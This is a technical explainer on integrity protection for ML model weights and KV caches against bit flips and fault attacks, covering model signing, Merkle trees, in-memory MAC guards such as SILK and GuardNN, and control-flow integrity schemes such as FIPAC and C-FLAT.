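NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in NGC, its online catalogue. OpenSSF worked with Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing data and models, on a prototype that signs models automatically when their creators upload them. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) sets out maturity levels for organisations that want to adopt signing.

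A Google engineer quoted by OpenSSF advises users to sign a model after training and "verify it every time you use it". A server normally verifies the files only when it loads them, then answers requests from the copy in GPU memory, possibly for weeks. Security engineers call this gap a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. If a bit flips in the GPU copy five minutes after the check, every answer until the next restart may use the damaged weight, although the signature on the file is still valid.

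Rechecking the file's signature every hour wouldn't detect changes to the weights in GPU memory. The server would have to check the weights in memory directly, and these may not match the file byte for byte because serving software often converts weights to another format or splits them among several GPUs as it loads them. An operator would need to calculate new reference values from the weights just after loading. The model's signature also doesn't cover the serving software, which someone would have to sign and check separately.

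### Lightweight checks while the model runs

Researchers have designed several methods to fill this gap without full cryptographic protection. *RADAR* (2021) divides each layer's weights into groups and derives a two-bit signature from a checksum of each group. During inference, it recalculates the signatures and compares them with stored copies. If a signature differs, it sets all the weights in that group to zero, because a few missing weights usually do less harm than one enormous weight. The signatures take up little space, but two bits can have only four values, so some changes to the weights will leave the signature unchanged.

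*HASHTAG* (2021) computes hashes only for the layers where bit flips would do the most damage. This saves time but depends on predicting the attacker's targets correctly. That prediction may fail, because in the DeepHammer experiments, when the most damaging bits were protected, the attack worked about as well by flipping others.

LM-Fix and FaR, the two defences in the JITterFlip experiments, are newer. LM-Fix monitors the weights while the model runs, whereas FaR rearranges the network before deployment and does not check for errors. Wang and colleagues cite 237 hours of computing time to rearrange a model with 334 million parameters, and estimate that the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in their study would take hundreds or thousands of hours.

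Meta describes another approach that records the normal range of each neuron's outputs and flags values outside it. This could in principle catch processor errors as well as damaged weights. It adds a lot of overhead, so Meta suggests checking only a sample of requests, which could easily miss a brief fault.

Neither LM-Fix nor FaR stopped JITterFlip's faults in the serving software. One fault increased perplexity about 36,000 times both with no defence and with FaR, and about 37,000 times with LM-Fix. The weights were still correct, so LM-Fix had nothing to repair. FaR makes the model less sensitive to small errors in its weights, which does not help when the server launches the wrong work on the GPU.

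RADAR and HASHTAG also check only weights, so they would also miss faults that leave the weights unchanged. Monitoring the server's behaviour could catch some of these, but Wang and colleagues point out that any such check also depends on control flow, which a fault could redirect.

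## How can cryptographic checks protect weights during inference?

A chip can protect weights during inference by storing a short tag for each block of weights, computed with a secret key. It recomputes the tag whenever it reads the block. If a bit has flipped, the new tag almost certainly won't match the stored one, and the chip can reject the block before it affects any output. Unlike a signature checked only at load time, this protects the copy in memory. In simulations, such checks have added less than 1% to running time, but they need extra circuits between the chip and its memory. On existing GPUs, software can only recheck the weights from time to time.

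### From one hash to a tree of hashes

The simplest check is to hash the whole model again and compare the result with the original hash. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) explain in *Sentry* that common hash functions work through the data in order and mix each piece with the result for the previous one, so a computer can't hash the pieces in parallel. Hashing a model with 1.6 billion parameters took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. With a single hash for the whole model, a server that needs only one part must also read all the rest to check that part.

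A Merkle tree solves both problems. The computer divides the model into blocks and hashes each one separately. It then hashes neighbouring pairs of hashes together, and repeats this until only one hash remains, called the root. With four blocks, A to D, the tree looks like this:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Blocks | a = hash(A), b = hash(B), c = hash(C), d = hash(D) |
| Pairs | p = hash(a, b), q = hash(c, d) |
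| Root | r = hash(p, q) |

To check block C, the computer hashes it to get c, combines c with the stored d to get q, and combines q with the stored p to get r. This check needs only one block and two stored hashes. Only the root has to be stored somewhere safe, because a change to d or p would also produce the wrong root.

A model with 70 billion 4-bit weights takes up 35 GB. That is about 4.3 million blocks of 8 KiB (8,192 bytes), and the hash tree over them has 23 levels of pairing. Checking one block therefore requires 23 stored hashes, or 736 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes.

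The blocks are independent, so a GPU can hash thousands of them at once. Gan and Ghodsi gave each GPU thread one 8 KiB block. On an RTX A6000, the workstation card used in the GPUHammer experiments, their fastest version ran 11 to 269 times as fast as ordinary model-signing software on a CPU. This was usually the version that hashed the weights in place in memory. With SHA-256, the speed-up was at most 30 times, because modern CPUs have special instructions for that function.

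Gan and Ghodsi check a model as it loads, and they assume that any tampering happened before the model reached GPU memory. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) propose repeating this kind of check after loading. They say that hashing on the GPU cuts the time to check a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, and one of their example commands rechecks a running model every 30 seconds. They also want hardware evidence that the check ran correctly, but this depends on Intel technology that was not yet available.

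Checking the model on the processor that runs it narrows the gap between check and use to about 30 seconds in that example, although they argue that it eliminates the gap.

Checking much more often soon adds a lot of overhead. To generate a token, a GPU normally reads nearly all of a model's weights, unless the model is a mixture of experts. The A6000 can read 768 GB per second, so one pass over 35 GB takes at least 46 milliseconds. A separate check before every token would at least double the amount of data the GPU reads from memory. Checking each block as the GPU reads it for the computation avoids the second read.

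### A tag for every block

Memory guards do this with a message authentication code (MAC) for each block. The guard is a circuit between the chip and its external memory. It keeps the secret key on the chip, while the tags sit in ordinary memory with the data. Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *MgX*, give the standard formula, which in simplified form is:

tag = MAC(key; data, address, version)

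The address ties the block to its position. Without it, an attacker could swap two blocks along with their tags, and both would still pass the check. Including the address also lets the check detect a hardware error that fetches the wrong block.

The version number prevents replay, in which an attacker saves an old block with its valid tag and puts both back later. Without it, if an operator updated a model to remove a dangerous behaviour and stored the new weights at the same addresses, the old blocks would still pass the check. An attacker who can only flip a few bits would struggle to swap or replay blocks, but a compromised component that can write to memory, as in Eclypsium's demonstration, could do either.

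Encrypted weights still need a tag, because a bit flipped in memory can remain flipped after decryption. Memory encryption commonly uses a secret string of bits, called a pad, and flips each data bit where the pad has a 1. If the data are 0101 and the pad is 0011, the memory holds 0110. If a fault flips the first stored bit, giving 1110, decryption applies the pad again and produces 1101, which is the original data with its first bit flipped.

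### Why weights are easier to protect than caches

Version numbers cause most of the overhead in the conventional method. A general-purpose processor can write to any address at any time, so it needs a separate version number for every small block. According to Hua and colleagues, Intel's SGX, a protection system for ordinary processors, uses a 56-bit version number for every 64 bytes, which adds 11% to storage and memory traffic. These numbers don't fit on the chip, and if they are kept in untrusted memory, an attacker can restore an old version number along with the old data. The processor therefore also needs a Merkle tree over the version numbers, with the root on the chip, and one read can then require several more.

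Weights don't change during inference, so a single version number covers all of them. The chip keeps this number in a small counter and increases it when someone loads a new model. It doesn't need a tree, because no version numbers are stored outside the chip. The intermediate results of an image classifier do change, but in a fixed order, so the chip can work out their version from the input and layer numbers.

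MgX uses this shortcut and attaches one 8-byte tag to each kilobyte. In simulations with four image classifiers, it slowed inference by less than 1%, compared with 15% for the conventional method.

*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020), a related design by the same researchers, sets the block size to match the chunks that the accelerator moves, which were 512 bytes in their example. In simulation, protecting both secrecy and integrity increased memory traffic by 2.4%, compared with 35.3% for the conventional method. The effect on speed is less clear. The text gives an average overhead of "1.05%", but a table lists the running time for one classifier as 1.05 times the original, which is a 5% overhead. The physical prototype, on a reconfigurable chip, only encrypted the data, so it would not have detected a flipped bit.

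GuardNN also hashes the weights, the input, the output and the sequence of instructions, then signs those hashes with a private key built into the chip. A remote user can use the signature to verify which model and instructions produced the output, even if an attacker controls the host computer.

A language model's KV cache is harder to protect because many requests grow at different rates, and one counter can't cover them all. The chip must track each request's data separately.

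### Small blocks or large ones

These are the costs of 16-byte tags for the 35 GB model:

| Data covered by each tag | Number of tags | Total size of tags | Share of the model's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 547 million | 8.75 GB | 25% |
| 512 bytes | 68 million | 1.1 GB | 3.1% |
| 8 KiB | 4.3 million | 68 MB | 0.2% |

The chip must read the tags again each time it reads the weights. With 512-byte blocks, it reads an extra 1.1 GB to generate one token.

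Large blocks save memory but delay the integrity check. If data arrives at 4 bytes per clock cycle, the last byte of an 8 KiB block arrives 2,048 cycles after the transfer begins, and the chip can't check the tag until then. For a 512-byte block, the wait is 128 cycles. The chip can store the large block until the check finishes, which takes buffer space and time, or it can start computing at once and hold back the results until then, which lets unchecked data enter the computation.

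Designs for ordinary main memory often use very small blocks. *Probabilistic Tracker Management Policies for Low-Cost and Scalable Rowhammer Mitigation* (2024) describes two, SafeGuard and CSI:Rowhammer, that store a MAC for every 64 bytes. According to the paper, such a check detects a Rowhammer attack only after bits have flipped, so data may be lost if there are too many flips to repair. This data loss matters much less for weights, because the server can reload the damaged block from the original file.

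### Checks hidden inside the weights

*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a hardware design for models with heavily quantized weights, avoids most of the separate tags by hiding small checks in the weights. It divides 4-bit weights into 256-byte units of 512 weights each and hides a 36-bit check in the lowest bits of the 512 weights. These bits matter least, because flipping one moves its weight by only one step.

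It does this without setting aside 36 fixed positions. Each bit of the check is the parity of a secret selection of the weights' lowest bits, meaning whether the selection contains an odd or even number of 1s. For example, suppose four weights have the lowest bits 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the secret selection covers weights 1, 2 and 4. The selected bits include two 1s, so the parity is even. If the check requires odd parity, the software can flip any one of the three selected bits, so it can choose the one that affects the model least.

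Accuracy depends heavily on which weights hold the checks. On TinyLlama, a small language model, hiding the checks in fixed positions increased perplexity by 29.5%. Choosing the least harmful bits reduced the increase to 0.45%, and adjusting later weights to compensate reduced it to 0.07%. The average increase stayed below 0.4% for every 4-bit model in the study.

Hiding a check in the weights changes the weights that the check depends on. SILK avoids this circularity with a running secret state, which starts from a 128-bit key and a description of the data's position and format. For each unit, the guard mixes that unit's upper bits and the previous unit's lowest bits into the state, then produces the 36-bit check. The unit's own lowest bits enter the state one step later, when they are final. Any change to a unit therefore alters the state by the time the guard reaches the next unit, and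 an attacker can't predict the later checks. After 32 units, or 8 KiB, the chain ends with an ordinary 16-byte tag, which is stored separately.

The data then pass through three gates:

| Gate | What must pass | What may happen next | Chance that altered weights pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | The unit's own check | The unit waits in a buffer | 2^−36 for a blind change, about 2^−27 for the best attack tested |
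| Confirm | The next unit's check as well | The unit enters the computation | About 2^−30 |
| Commit | The 16-byte tag for the whole 8 KiB | Results leave the chip | About 2^−122 |

A blind guess at a 36-bit check has a one in 69 billion chance of succeeding. SILK locks the key after 64 failures, so an attacker gets about 65 guesses, and the probability that one succeeds is about 65 / 2^36, or roughly 2^−30 (one in a billion). Requiring the next two units to pass instead of one lowers this probability to 2^−61. For the final tag, the probability is 64 / 2^128 = 2^−122. If the tag fails, the chip discards the results.

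These bounds assume that Ascon, the cipher component behind the running state, behaves ideally. Forgeries of full-size checks would be far too rare to observe, so Qi and colleagues also tested the confirm gate with checks of only 4 to 8 bits, and the results agreed with the formula. The lock creates a different risk, because an attacker who can't forge a check might still cause 64 failures and stop the model from running. SILK's threat model excludes attacks that only interrupt service.

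When the chip read all the weights of the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B, SILK added 0.41% to the running time. A conventional guard with a short separate tag for every 256-byte unit and a full tag for every 32 units added 1.95%. With 512-byte units, the conventional guard added 1.19%, so SILK's advantage depends partly on which conventional guard it is compared with. A guard that computed first and checked each segment later added 0.25%, but it let unchecked weights into the computation.

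SILK works best when the chip reads weights in order. Reading 512 bytes from an arbitrary place requires transferring 8.7 times as much data, because the guard has to follow the chain from its start. SILK's guard logic also takes up 28% more area than the conventional guard's.

Qi and colleagues simulated the circuit and produced a layout-ready description of it, but did not manufacture a chip. Their accelerator was far smaller than a data-centre GPU. An operator couldn't add SILK to an existing GPU, because the guard has to sit between the processor and its memory.

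*SANAI* (2026) takes a similar but less ambitious approach, hiding error-correcting bits in the weights and using a key to control recovery. The paper describes this as fault tolerance with lightweight access control and claims no cryptographic guarantee.

### Protecting data that changes

SILK also covers the KV cache and other intermediate results. It can't choose the best bits for these in advance, so it uses spare codes instead. An 8-bit integer can represent −128 to 127, but many quantized models use only −127 to 127. SILK treats −128 as a second way to write zero, so every zero can carry one bit of the check without changing its value. If there aren't enough zeros, SILK changes the lowest bits of other values. For an 8-bit KV cache, about 85% of the check bits had to be stored this way. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell by 0.4 percentage points, which could be due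 to chance.

The chip keeps a small record of the version, length and secret state of each growing stream of cached data. A 44 KiB table holds up to 1,024 of these records. When the table is full, the guard encrypts older records, tags them and moves them to external memory. The table never filled up in the timing tests, so they don't show how much this process would slow a busy server.

The guard can also protect the block table. A tag on each cache block would not have stopped BlockJack, because the wrong block would still have a valid tag for its own address. A check on the table would catch the flip. In a model of the 4-byte-per-cycle system, protecting the table added 0.41 percentage points to SILK's running time and 6.07 points to that of the guard that checks whole segments late. The chip needs the block number before it can request the next data, so a long wait for that number adds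 to the running time.

### How much harm does a flipped bit in a shared cache do?

When many requests begin with the same text, such as the operator's instructions, vLLM keeps one shared copy of its keys and values. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, measured what happens when one bit in a shared block flips. They changed the bits in software and assumed an attacker could choose the bit position.

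Qwen3-8B, the main test model, stored the cache in the 16-bit format bfloat16. In 2,400 trials, bit flips in 13 of the 16 positions almost always left the text coherent, though it often differed from the original. For example, one answer changed from mentioning "Hydrogen" and "Helium" to "Hydrogen" and "Oxygen". Flipping the lowest fraction bit changed 20% of responses on average, while flipping the top exponent bit changed 92% and usually produced obvious nonsense.

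Only the outputs of requests that shared the damaged block changed. The effect showed no sign of fading over the next 100 requests because the server kept reusing the same copy, and a frequently used block can stay in memory for hours.

A changed answer may still be right, however. In a follow-up study, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, counted how often a correct answer became wrong. These are the results for flips in the top fraction bit:

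| Task | Correct answers that changed | Correct answers that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs (MBPP+) | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

The trivia figure is less alarming than it looks because very few trivia answers changed at all. The scoring also counted some reworded answers as wrong, and after reading the answers themselves, the researchers put the harmful share at 47%. Harmless causes can have similar effects. Processing requests in different groups changed 11% of the programming answers, though it made none of them wrong. It made 1.5% of the multiple-choice answers wrong, compared with 3.8% for a flip.

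Nearly all the harm occurred on questions that the undamaged model sometimes got wrong when asked repeatedly, so an operator who looked only at the answers would have trouble telling the fault from the model's ordinary mistakes. In a separate test, the model had instructions to refuse requests for medical advice. After 11 of 30 flips, it gave the refusal but then made a medical claim. All these cases came from two of the 100 test requests.

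### A hash check on each reuse

Yamamoto and Matsuura propose checking the cached block instead of the output. The KV cache keeps growing, but vLLM never rewrites a full block, so the server can hash the block's keys and values with SHA-256 when it is complete and again each time a new request reuses it. If the hashes differ, the server discards the block and recomputes it from the text. The check caught all 120 injected flips, with no false alarms in 3,000 normal requests.

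The server produced 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it, so any slowdown was too small to measure. But the test machine handled one request at a time, and its CPU and GPU shared one memory. On most servers, the CPU would have to fetch about 2.25 MiB from the GPU for each block it checked, or 13.5 MiB per request for the six shared blocks in this experiment.

A bit can also flip after the check but before the GPU reads the block. The damage then lasts for one batch of requests, because the next check will detect it. If a bit flips before the server records the first hash, the hash will match the damaged data and later checks will pass.

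The vLLM developers declined the patch in 2026 because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments. Their view has some support, since researchers have physically flipped a chosen bit only in the short-lived cache of a single request, not in a long-lived shared block. But accidental errors could do the same damage, and the check would catch those too.

*KVGuard* (2026) checks for software bugs that let a request read a cache block without permission or before it has been filled. It adds 3.0% to 7.4% to the time per token. It would not detect a flipped value in a block that the request is allowed to read.

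### When does a check need a secret key?

Yamamoto and Matsuura argue that "cryptographic collision resistance is unnecessary" for their check because a fault changes only a few bits. They suggest faster functions, such as xxHash3 or BLAKE3, could replace SHA-256. Collision resistance means nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. An attacker would have to choose both the original block and the altered one to exploit a collision. In the researchers' scenario, the model computes the original block from the operator's text, so their claim is reasonable.

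The attacker's harder task is to find a different block that matches one existing hash. A fast checksum may not prevent that. If the checksum adds up all the values, raising one value by 1 and lowering another by 1 leaves the total unchanged. A single flip can't do this, and the experiments injected only single flips, so they don't show whether a fast checksum would withstand several chosen flips. Real Rowhammer attackers seldom have such fine control, as the unwanted flips in the ROBBIN experiments showed. Still, SHA-256 added no measurable overhead in the test, so there is little reason to replace it with something less secure. BLAKE3 would avoid the problem because it is both fast and cryptographic.

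Whether the check also needs a secret key depends mainly on who can change the reference value:

| What changes the data | Where the reference value is | Sufficient check |
|---|---|---|
| An accidental error | Anywhere | A good checksum |
| An attacker who can flip a few chosen bits | Out of the attacker's reach | A cryptographic hash |
| A program or component that can write freely | Out of its reach | A cryptographic hash |
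| A program or component that can write freely | Beside the data | A MAC that includes position and version, with the key out of its reach |

If the hash is unkeyed, an attacker who can overwrite both a block and its hash can make them match. Rowhammer alone would rarely be enough, because a new SHA-256 hash differs from the old one in about 128 of its 256 bits, and the attacker would have to flip exactly those. With a Merkle tree, only the root needs safe storage, so an unkeyed hash can protect a whole model if the root is on the chip or on another machine.

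A key is also useless if the guard will make a valid tag for anyone. The malicious Python module in Stealthium's test changed weights through the GPU's normal functions, so a guard that tags everything the chip writes would have tagged those changes too. SILK avoids this for weights because trusted software creates their checks in advance and the guard only verifies them.

### Faults that a tag can't detect

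GuardNN, MgX and SILK all assume that an attacker can't change anything inside the chip. This is reasonable for Rowhammer, which disturbs external memory, but not for a voltage glitch or a laser. Once a block has passed its check, the chip copies the weights into internal buffers and may use them for many requests in a batch. The tag can't reveal a bit flip in those buffers, because the weights in external memory still match it. It also can't reveal a multiplication error; detecting one would require a check on the arithmetic itself.

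The comparison is another weak point. A tag may be 128 bits long, but comparing it with the recomputed one gives a single yes or no. If a fault turns "no" into "yes", or makes the processor skip the instruction that rejects the block, inference proceeds with the altered weights. SILK's bound of 2^−122 on the chance of guessing a valid tag applies only if the guard compares the tags correctly.

In Yamamoto and Matsuura's software check, the comparison is an ordinary branch in the host's memory, much like the branches that JITterFlip changed. One flipped bit there could disable the check for every block until the server restarts. A longer tag or a stronger hash would not prevent this, so the operator would have to protect the branch as well as the weights.

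## How does control-flow integrity detect faults on ordinary processors?

A program can detect many control-flow faults by keeping a running value, called the state, that changes with every block of code it executes. If a fault makes the processor skip a block or jump to the wrong one, the state will almost certainly no longer match the value the compiler calculated in advance. This catches many faults that ordinary control-flow integrity (CFI) misses, but not a fault that sends the program down the wrong one of two permitted paths, as in the smartcard example.

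### Labels that stop software attacks

CFI began as a defence against software attacks. In *Control-Flow Integrity*, Abadi, Budiu and colleagues (2005) assumed that an attacker could exploit a bug to overwrite anything in a program's data memory, including addresses the program would later jump to. Their method puts a label at every permitted destination of such a jump, and the program checks for the label before it jumps.

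In one example, a sorting function receives the address of another function that compares two numbers. The two permitted functions, "less than" and "greater than", both begin with the label 17, and the sorting function checks for 17 before it calls the address. If an attacker has replaced the address with that of other code, the label won't match and the program stops.

Only jumps whose destination can vary, such as calls through a stored address and returns from a function, need a check. Most jumps need no check because their destination is written into the instruction, and the method assumes that nobody can change the instructions. The checks increased the running time of benchmark programs by 16% on average and 45% in the worst case. A later survey, also titled *Control-Flow Integrity*, reports that several production compilers now include the technique.

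A fault attacker can break these assumptions. Rowhammer can change a stored instruction, including the fixed destination of a jump. A glitch can make the processor skip the label check, or corrupt the register that holds the address of the next instruction, so that the processor jumps from a point where the program contains no jump. Abadi and colleagues state that their design does not aim to provide fault tolerance. Schilling, Nasahl and Mangard point out in *FIPAC* (2021) that a single well-aimed fault can bypass most CFI schemes built against software attacks.

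### A state that depends on the whole path

CFI schemes designed to detect faults keep a running state S. When the program enters block b, it replaces S with S′ = f(S, b), where f mixes the old state with a number that identifies the block. Each state depends on the one before, so an error carries into later states. At certain points, the program compares the state with the value it should have there.

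A small example has four blocks. Block A branches to either B or C, and both lead to D. The state is a 4-bit number, from 0 to 15, and starts at 1. The blocks are numbered A = 5, B = 2, C = 9 and D = 4. The update rule f(S, b) is the remainder when 3S + b is divided by 16. After A, the state is 3 × 1 + 5 = 8. B then gives 3 × 8 + 2 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 10, while C gives 3 × 8 + 9 = 33, which leaves 1.

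This creates a problem at D, where the two paths merge. D would end in state 2 if the program came through B and state 7 if it came through C, and both would be correct. Every further branch could double the number of correct values, and soon a 4-bit state would have no wrong values left. The compiler therefore inserts a correction on one of the paths. Here, the program adds 9 after C, which changes the state from 1 to 10, the same as after B. D then ends in state 2 on both paths.

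| What runs | State after A | State after the middle block | State after correction | State after D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 8 | 10 | No correction | 2 |
| A, C, D | 8 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| A, D (a fault skips the middle block) | 8 | – | – | 12 |
| A, a foreign block numbered 7, D | 8 | 15 | No correction | 1 |
| C, D (a fault skips A) | – | 12 | 5 | 3 |

A check for the value 2 after D detects the faults in the last three rows. The bottom row shows why the program has to add the correction to the state instead of setting the state to 10. Setting it would erase the evidence that A never ran, and D would end with the correct value.

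An attacker could also skip the check, but the state would normally still be wrong at the next check. Detection isn't certain, because a deviation can produce the correct state by chance. If f mixes its inputs well, this happens for a random deviation with probability about 2^−k, where k is the number of bits in the state. That is 1 in 16 for the 4-bit state in this example, 1 in 65,536 for 16 bits and 1 in 4.3 billion for 32 bits.

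### Pointer authentication on Arm processors

The simplest versions of this method XOR the state with a fixed number at each block, which flips each bit of the state where the number has a 1. This works against accidental faults, but anyone who can read the program can calculate every state. An attacker who combines a fault with a software bug could jump to a forbidden function and then set the state to the expected value.

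FIPAC prevents this with a secret key, which the operating system keeps where ordinary programs can't read it. It uses pointer authentication, a feature of newer Arm processors that computes a short MAC to protect stored addresses. FIPAC uses the feature's instructions to compute a MAC of each block's address, which it XORs into a 16-bit state.

The overhead depends on how often the program checks the state. On average, benchmark programs took 35% longer with a single check at the end, 39% longer with a check at the end of every function, and 105% longer with a check after every block. Schilling and colleagues had no chip with the required version of the feature, so they ran the tests on a Raspberry Pi and replaced each MAC instruction with four simple operations. In *EC-CFI*, Nasahl, Sultana and colleagues (2023) give only 22% for FIPAC with a check at the end of every function, perhaps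 because they used a different kind of average.

Infrequent checks are risky when the state is short. Schilling and colleagues calculate that after 100,000 updates without a check, there is a 78% chance that the wrong state has matched the right one at least once. They treat every update as a fresh 1 in 65,536 chance of a match, so the probability is 1 − (1 − 2^−16)^100,000. This seems pessimistic for a program that returns to its normal path soon after the fault. According to the paper's update formula, FIPAC XORs the same value into the state for a given block whether the state is right or wrong, so two different states stay different as long as the program runs the correct blocks.

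FIPAC updates the state once per block, so it can't detect a skipped instruction inside a block unless the developer adds extra updates by hand. Moro and colleagues protect against such skips without cryptography by making the program execute each instruction twice. Copying a number from one register to another has the same effect whether it happens once or twice, so the result is still correct if one copy is skipped. Adding a number to a register twice would give the wrong total, so their method first copies the old value to a spare register and then adds from there, which makes both steps safe to repeat.

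They worked out replacements of this kind for almost all of the 151 instructions in an Arm instruction set and formally verified their fault tolerance. The longest replacement uses 14 instructions in place of one. The method assumes that an attacker can skip only one instruction at a time. Skipping two within a few clock cycles is possible but requires much more expensive equipment.

### Code that decrypts only on the right path

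With FIPAC, the processor keeps running the wrong code until the next check, and that code may do harm in the meantime. Other designs avoid the delay by encrypting the program so that it decrypts properly only if the state is right.

*Sponge-Based Control-Flow Protection for IoT Devices* (Werner, Unterluggauer and colleagues, 2018) adds a circuit that decrypts each instruction after the processor fetches it and before the processor interprets it. The circuit computes (P, z′) = f(C, z), where C is the encrypted instruction, z is the current state, P is the decrypted instruction and z′ is the next state. The name comes from the cryptographic sponge, a construction that absorbs input into an internal state and produces output from it. After a skipped instruction or a forbidden jump, z is wrong, so the following instructions decrypt to random bits. This scheme also needs corrections where paths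 merge, and the program stores them next to its branch and jump instructions.

SOFIA, an earlier design, also encrypts the program but checks it with MACs. Werner and colleagues consider the MAC check a single point of failure, because a fault could change the signal that reports an error. The sponge-based design doesn't depend on such a signal, because the processor can't execute the right instructions without the right state. On their test processor, about 75% of bit patterns are not valid instructions, so a processor with the wrong state should meet an invalid one within about two cycles. They regard random instructions as safe because an attacker can't choose them, though this is less reassuring if the processor controls a machine that could hurt someone.

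Neither design works on existing processors. EC-CFI achieves something similar on recent Intel processors by using their built-in memory encryption to encrypt each function under a different key. Before a call, the program updates its state, which selects the key. If a fault redirects the program to a function that it shouldn't call from there, the processor decrypts that function with the wrong key and gets nonsense.

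This approach is slow because Intel's hardware wasn't designed to switch keys at every function call. EC-CFI has to switch between several versions of a page table instead, which made benchmark programs take 6.63 times as long on average. When Nasahl and colleagues emulated a small hardware change that would let a program select the key directly, the programs took only 1.15 times as long. These timings leave out the overhead of the memory encryption itself, which Intel puts at no more than 2.2% for certain workloads. The researchers analysed the design's security on paper and did not inject any faults. EC-CFI also can't detect a skipped instruction within a function.

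### Control circuits inside a chip

Faults can also affect circuits that run no software. Many chips contain finite-state machines, small control circuits that move through a fixed set of states. One that controls an encryption unit might go from "load" to "encrypt" to "output". If a fault made it jump from "load" to "output", the chip could release unencrypted data.

*SCFI* (Nasahl, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) replaces the part of the circuit that chooses the next state. The new circuit mixes the current state, the incoming control signals and a correction value so that one flipped bit changes many bits of the output. The output is then very unlikely to be a valid state, and an invalid state sends the machine into an error state that it can't leave. The designer chooses a protection level N, and an attacker should need at least N faults to succeed.

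This increased the area of the tested circuits by an average of 9.6%, 21.8% and 27.1% for N = 2, 3 and 4. Building N copies of the same logic and comparing the results increased the area by 17.5%, 42.9% and 67.6%.

At N = 2, the machine should withstand any single fault, but 32 of 7,644 simulated single bit flips in the mixing circuit (0.42%) still sent it to a wrong state. The part of the circuit that works out which control signal is active also uses selector signals that are only one bit wide, so a fault there could send the machine to a different permitted state.

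This table compares the designs, with SOFIA's figures as Werner and colleagues report them:

| Design | What it needs | Increase in running time | Increase in size | Faults it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPAC | A recent Arm processor | 35% to 105% | 54% to 97% more code | One wrong jump between blocks, unless the attacker also skips every later check |
| SOFIA | A modified processor | 141% | 203% more code | One wrong jump, unless a second fault hides the MAC error |
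| Sponge-based protection | A modified processor | 9.1% | 19.8% more code | A skip or wrong jump succeeds with probability 2^−32 in the version tested |
| EC-CFI | A recent Intel processor | 563%, or 15% with a hardware change | 83% to 86% more code | One jump outside the permitted calls, though two precise faults might succeed |
| SCFI | A redesigned control circuit | Slightly lower maximum clock speed | 9.6% to 27.1% more circuit area | N − 1 faults by design, with the exceptions above |

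The running times come from different benchmarks and processors, so small differences between them mean little. The sponge-based design has the lowest software overhead, but its circuit takes up about a third of the processor's area.

### Recording the path for someone else to check

All these designs try to stop a program that has gone wrong. Control-flow attestation instead records the program's path and sends the evidence to a verifier on another machine.

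Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016) built *C-FLAT*, a system of this kind for small devices. At every branch, a protected part of the processor computes a new hash H_i = H(H_prev, N_i), where H_prev is the previous hash and N_i identifies the block that has just run. The device signs the final hash together with a random challenge that the verifier sent at the start, so an attacker can't reuse an old report. The verifier then compares the hash with a list of hashes for the permitted paths.

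C-FLAT doesn't add corrections where paths merge, so different permitted paths produce different hashes. In the four-block example, leaving out the correction would give a final state of 2 through B and 7 through C, so a verifier could tell which block had run. But a program with many branches has a huge number of permitted paths, and each additional repetition of a loop would produce another hash. C-FLAT therefore hashes each loop separately and reports how many times the program took each route through it.

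The main test used a syringe pump controlled by a program of 13,000 instructions. One attack changed the variable that sets how much liquid the pump dispenses. The program made only permitted jumps, so CFI would not have detected the attack. But the pump's motor loop ran the wrong number of times, and the report included that number, so a verifier who knew the intended dose could see that the pump had given a different one. Attestation added 1.2 seconds to the delivery of 0.5 millilitres, which can take an hour in medical use.

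The verifier would learn about the wrong dose only after the pump had delivered it. Attestation also requires the verifier to know which permitted path was correct, and that may depend on inputs that only the device has seen. Abera and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat model. A fault inside the protected part of the processor could make it produce a valid signature on a false record.

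### When the wrong path is a permitted one

Suppose block A in the earlier example checks whether the number of failed password attempts is below a limit. If so, B lets the user try again. Otherwise, C locks the device. The state after D is 2 in both cases. If a fault sends the program to B when it should go to C, every check passes.

A fault can cause this by changing a number being compared, the one-bit result, or the branch instruction that acts on the result. FIPAC and EC-CFI leave the problem to other defences. Developers often repeat the comparison after the branch, but an attacker can repeat the fault too. Every copy of the branch also typically relies on the same circuit to select the next address.

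*Securing Conditional Branches in the Presence of Fault Attacks* (Schilling, Werner and Mangard, 2018) closes much of this gap by making the comparison produce a longer result and mixing that result into the state. The program first multiplies every number by a fixed constant. If the constant is 7, then 3 becomes 21 and 5 becomes 35. Sums and differences of these numbers are still multiples of 7, but flipping a single bit never turns one multiple of 7 into another.

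To find out whether 3 is less than 5, the program calculates 21 − 35 = −14. An unsigned 8-bit number can't be negative, so the processor stores 256 − 14 = 242. The program adds 1 and divides by 7, which leaves a remainder of 5. The remainder is 5 whenever the first number is less than the second. Otherwise, the subtraction doesn't wrap around, and the remainder is 1. If a fault changes 21 to 20, the remainder is 4, which is neither of the valid results.

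The actual design uses 32-bit numbers and the constant 63,877. Its two results for a less-than comparison are 35,552 and 29,982, which differ in 15 bits. An attacker would have to flip exactly those bits to turn one into the other.

The processor still branches as usual, but the next block adds the comparison's result to the state. In the four-block example, the state after A is 8. B should begin with 8 + 5 = 13, because the program should go there only if the result is 5. C should begin with 8 + 1 = 9. If the result is 1 but a fault sends the program to B, the state there is 9 instead of 13, and a later check will detect the error. The compiler adjusts the correction after C so that the two valid paths still merge.

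The researchers compared this method with repeating the branch six times. All the programs in their tests already had basic CFI:

| Task | Basic CFI only | Branch repeated six times | Protected comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two whole numbers | 20 cycles | 91 cycles | 63 cycles |
| Compare two lists of 128 numbers | 1,689 cycles | 10,210 cycles | 8,905 cycles |
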